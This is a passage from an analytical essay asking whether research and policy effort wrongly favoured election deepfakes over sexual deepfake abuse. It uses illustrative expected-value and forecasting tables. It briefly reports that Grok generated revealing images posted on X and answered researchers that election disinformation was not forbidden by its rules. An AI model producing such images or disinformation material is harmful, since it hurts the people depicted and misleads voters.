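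However, the data were never poor enough to support this explanation. Deeptrace had published its audit by the autumn of 2019. Stephan cites a survey from the same year in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, in which 14.1% of respondents said that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The sample was not representative, and the images were not all deepfakes. But the case for preparing for election deepfakes rested mostly on hypothetical scenarios at the time, so an agenda based on the available data would have put sexual deepfakes first.

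Victims' silence may have mattered more because it left campaigns without people to lead them. Bills are easier to pass when victims testify at hearings and publicly support them. Ayyub did not testify in 2019, so Congress heard about her from a law professor. Berry's willingness to speak publicly gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act a recognizable advocate. In South Korea, the National Assembly acted while reports from schools were raising the number of known victims. But newspapers were covering the scandal heavily at the time, so it is impossible to say whether the count made any difference.

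### Where election fakes did not come first

Several of these explanations do not fit the AI safety community well. Salience, the memory of 2016 and legislators' self-interest might explain why someone would put election fakes ahead of sexual ones, but most AI companies' frontier safety frameworks leave both to usage rules. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its framework covered persuasion until 2025. The company cited severity as its reason for dropping persuasion, though the timing, soon after the 2024 elections, would also fit the later part of Downs's cycle, when attention fades. AI safety researchers usually cite severity for their priorities too, and it fits the published frameworks better than any of the seven explanations does.

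## Were the priorities wrong given what was known?

Preparing for election fakes may have been reasonable, even though nobody has shown that a fake decided an election. People who did so can argue that the harm would have been enormous, that their precautions helped to prevent it, and that it may still come. They can also argue that AI research could have done little about sexual images anyway. Legislators and detection researchers might rely on different arguments, so each argument needs to be tested separately.

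### How bad would a decisive fake have to be?

In an example with invented numbers, two programmes cost the same. One tackles fake nudes, which harm 100,000 people a year, and cuts that number by 5%, sparing 5,000 people a year. The other tackles election fakes, which have a 1% chance each year of deciding a national election. It cuts that chance by 5%, or 0.05 percentage points, so on average it would prevent one decisive fake every 2,000 years.

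If a decisive fake does as much harm as fake nudes of *D* people, the programmes do equal good when 0.0005 × *D* = 5,000, that is, when *D* is 10 million.

Ten million is about 3% of the US population of roughly 340 million, so the election programme would break even there if a decisive fake harmed the average American about 3% as much as a fake nude harms its victim. Some people would put the harm higher because a president can start a war, and others would put it much lower because about half the voters in a close race prefer whoever wins.

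The answer also depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Yearly chance of a decisive fake | Cut in that chance | Cut in fake nudes | A decisive fake must be as bad as harm to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 10 million people |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 100 million |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 1 million |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 million |
| 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 10,000 |

Expected value doesn't settle whether preparing for election fakes was a mistake, because a sensible person in 2019 could have defended most of these rows, and anyone who already favours one programme can find numbers to support it. Effectiveness matters as much as probability, and hardly anyone has measured how effective either kind of programme is.

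However, funders usually decide where to spend the next dollar rather than choose between whole programmes, and Raza criticises the field on those terms. Raza accepts that political deepfakes are still a threat and that research on them should continue, but argues that precaution cannot justify the current ratio of effort.

Diminishing returns support Raza here. If every doubling of the work on a problem brings the same extra benefit, the best split of effort between two problems matches the ratio of those benefits. Raza counted 276 papers on public-figure video and one on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). That split would be right only if doubling the work on public-figure video did 276 times as much good as doubling it on NCII. Many of the 276 papers are about general-purpose face detectors, so the true ratio is less extreme, but even a ratio of 20 to one would need a strong defence.

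### Did preparation prevent the harm?

Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans "all mattered" in 2024. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections that year. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, TikTok automatically labelled some AI-generated posts, and OpenAI blocked pictures of real people.

Raza considers the claim that research deterred the harm and finds it weak for three reasons:

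- People caught the fakes. Journalists and ordinary users identified a video that seemed to bring the Indonesian dictator Suharto back to life, and fact-checkers used context to flag the Slovak recording. Reporters and subpoenas exposed the source of the Biden robocall. Where anyone used detection software, it was mostly to confirm what people had already worked out.
- The big platforms' transparency reports for 2024 describe how they enforced their content rules, but record no deepfake detectors running widely enough to protect several national elections.
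- Nobody has documented a fake that detection suppressed and that would otherwise have caused the predicted disaster.

These are good reasons to doubt that detectors protected the elections, but much weaker reasons to doubt that other precautions did. Deterrence, for example, leaves no suppressed fakes to find, because the fakes are never made. The magician who made the Biden robocall said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, but the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Tuquero notes that the episode wasn't repeated. Other consultants may have feared prosecution, or they may have noticed that Biden won easily despite the robocall.

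Meta and OpenAI told the press that their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the American candidates. Many of those users probably wanted a joke, and anyone determined to deceive could have tried another tool. American intelligence officials listed the tools' restrictions among the obstacles facing foreign operatives, but the operatives had other methods. A Russian network, Storm-1516, used a staged video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. There is no sign that videos like this changed the election result, so AI versions probably wouldn't have either.

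Public warnings may have helped too. R Street Institute's *AI and elections* attributes voters' resilience in 2024 to their scepticism about online information. But warnings may also have made voters doubt genuine videos, as happened in the experiment described earlier.

Comparing the 2024 and 2026 elections gives a better idea of how much this mattered, and fakes did not visibly decide either one. Some defences were weaker by 2026. Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The Brennan Center got convincing fakes from every image tool it tried, and Ahmed reports that Grok's response to the researchers was that the chatbot's rules did not list election disinformation as a forbidden activity. Other defences were stronger. More states had election deepfake laws, and Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election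 war rooms*, reported that the leading AI companies had set up teams for the midterms.

Countries also differed in how much they prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they knew of no country voting in 2024 where AI misinformation had come close to the impact people feared. If preparation had been the main protection, at least one badly prepared country would probably have suffered, though nobody has ranked countries by preparation to check. Simon and Altay's explanation is that mass persuasion is difficult, which would be true with or without precautions.

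Preparation probably stopped some fakes, but it is unlikely to be the main reason none proved decisive. Legislators and AI companies deserve a little of the credit, and detection researchers very little.

### Could a decisive fake still come?

Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said in late 2025 that anyone who thought the danger had passed after 2024 "needs to wake up". She said the technology was improving and that politicians and bad actors were growing more comfortable with it, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Raza calls the possibility of a later catastrophe the strongest objection to moving effort elsewhere and agrees that 2028 may look different from 2024.

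Each election without a decisive fake should still lower the estimate, but by how much depends on how many elections one counts. Suppose a forecaster starts out undecided between two views. On one, a fake decides one election in ten, and on the other, one in 1,000. An uneventful election has a 90% chance of happening on the alarming view and a 99.9% chance on the reassuring one, so each one shifts belief a little towards the second:

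| Elections without a decisive fake | Belief in the alarming view | Estimated chance at the next election |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A forecaster should hardly change their mind based on the American elections of 2024 and 2026 alone, but should nearly abandon the alarming view after counting the 60 or more countries that voted in 2024.

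The second forecaster would be somewhat overconfident. A fake can decide only a close election, and many of the 60 were not close. A fake could also decide an election without anyone being able to prove it. If observers could recognise only half of all decisive fakes, belief in the alarming view after 60 elections would be about 5% instead of 0.2%. The elections weren't independent tests either, since people everywhere used much the same tools.

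The main reason not to extrapolate from past elections is that the tools are now better, but people have made this argument before. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019, the 2020 American election, Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and AI photo editing on smartphones in 2024. They also cite a 1912 bill in Congress, which died in the Senate, that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. The tools kept improving and harm on the predicted scale didn't follow, so a forecaster should now give less weight to news of a better tool. Evidence that the new tools had solved the problem of reaching and persuading voters would deserve much more weight.

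Fakes could also do harm without deciding an election. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), experts said the real harm in the 2026 midterms may have been deeper divisions and lost trust. The table can't be used to test this, because a slow loss of trust would build up across elections rather than occur in some and not others.

The chance that the harm is still to come justifies keeping some people at work on it, but not giving it most of a field's effort while other harms that the field could reduce are growing.

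### Would more AI research have reduced the abuse?

Some critics of the two position papers would argue that sexual deepfakes spread because police don't investigate, platforms don't remove them and schools don't deal with the boys who make them, and that a better algorithm would fix none of these problems.

Raza replies that the abuse could not have reached its present scale without generative AI. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that AI research would help, because a technology can make a problem much worse without providing any way to reverse it.

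Qiwei and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They agree that law and policy are essential, but argue that laws take years to pass while generative AI changes in weeks. They point out that by the time Britain passed its Online Safety Act, abusers had moved from face-swapping to newer image generators. This example is weaker than it looks, because the Act's offence covers sharing an intimate deepfake regardless of how it was made. Technical defences can become outdated faster than laws. Qiwei and colleagues concede that current methods of protecting photographs are brittle, and a new model may defeat them.

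Their evidence on displacement is better. They write that abuse shifted to Telegram and to platforms that ignore the law after Britain criminalised sharing, and that tools for making fakes remained available in South Korea after it banned possession, so legal measures alone leave gaps. They also cite the fight against child sexual abuse material, in which lawyers, engineers and campaigners have worked together, as a model for dealing with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

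Qiwei and colleagues also argue that because leading conferences celebrated the techniques that abusers now use, the field bears some moral responsibility for the consequences. That is a good reason for researchers to look for remedies and to be more careful about what they release, but it can't make those remedies effective.

So far, the measures with visible results have mostly used existing methods. xAI's restrictions sharply reduced the share of revealing images that Grok posted on X, and a prosecutor's seizure of eight websites ended the exposure of 19 European parliamentarians. No new technical defence against NCII has had a comparable result, but hardly anyone has done research on such defences.

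AI research might have helped more with scam calls than with fake nudes. Warning someone that the voice on the phone is synthetic addresses the harm, whereas labeling a nude as fake does not. Raza notes that signed records of where media came from can't provide this warning, because a live call carries no signature to check. A detector that worked during the call could have saved some people's money, but it would not have stopped scammers who don't use cloned voices.

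The objection that software can't solve a social problem also applies to election fakes. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, a Lawfare podcast episode from September 2025 (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), discussed how institutions, policy and law might respond to deepfakes' effects on information, with less emphasis on technology. If journalists and fact-checkers caught the political fakes, then detection research had little practical effect on elections either. The objection therefore gives researchers a reason to leave NCII alone, but no reason to keep working on detecting fake politicians.

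### What did people know in 2019?

It would be unfair to judge a choice made in 2019 by Grok's behaviour in 2026. Nobody in 2019 could have measured the effects of an image editor built into a social network, or counted thousands of AI-generated child abuse videos.

But by the end of that year Deeptrace had published its audit, a nudify app had gone on sale, and the three-country survey had found many people reporting abuse involving altered sexual images. Russian interference in 2016 hadn't depended on AI, so the case for expecting a decisive political deepfake still rested on reasoning about what the technology would soon allow.

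That reasoning remained common for years. Simon and Altay cite a large survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Such broad agreement makes it hard to call any one expert careless. But the survey measured concern rather than probability, and "false information" covers far more than fakes that change election results.

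Preparing for election fakes was reasonable given the evidence in 2019. Election officials had a duty to do so, and DARPA's job was to defend against foreign adversaries. The early forecasters also have a good excuse, because the 2018 report came out only three months after the Reddit forum opened. AI safety researchers working on catastrophic risks relied on a judgement about severity, which counting deepfakes could not confirm or refute.

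Civilian funders and detection researchers did almost nothing about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) after 2019, which is much harder to defend. The abuse was already happening and had been counted, so they didn't need to predict it. They also didn't need to abandon election fakes. If one paper or grant in 20 had gone to NCII, the rest of the field would have lost little, and there would now be some evidence on whether technical defences work.

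Companies that released image generators in 2022 knew even more, because DeepNude had been public for three years. OpenAI's early ban on uploading realistic faces to DALL-E 2 suggests that the danger was foreseeable. Stability AI removed most adult images from its training data only after the first release of Stable Diffusion. It could have done so before the release without a research breakthrough.
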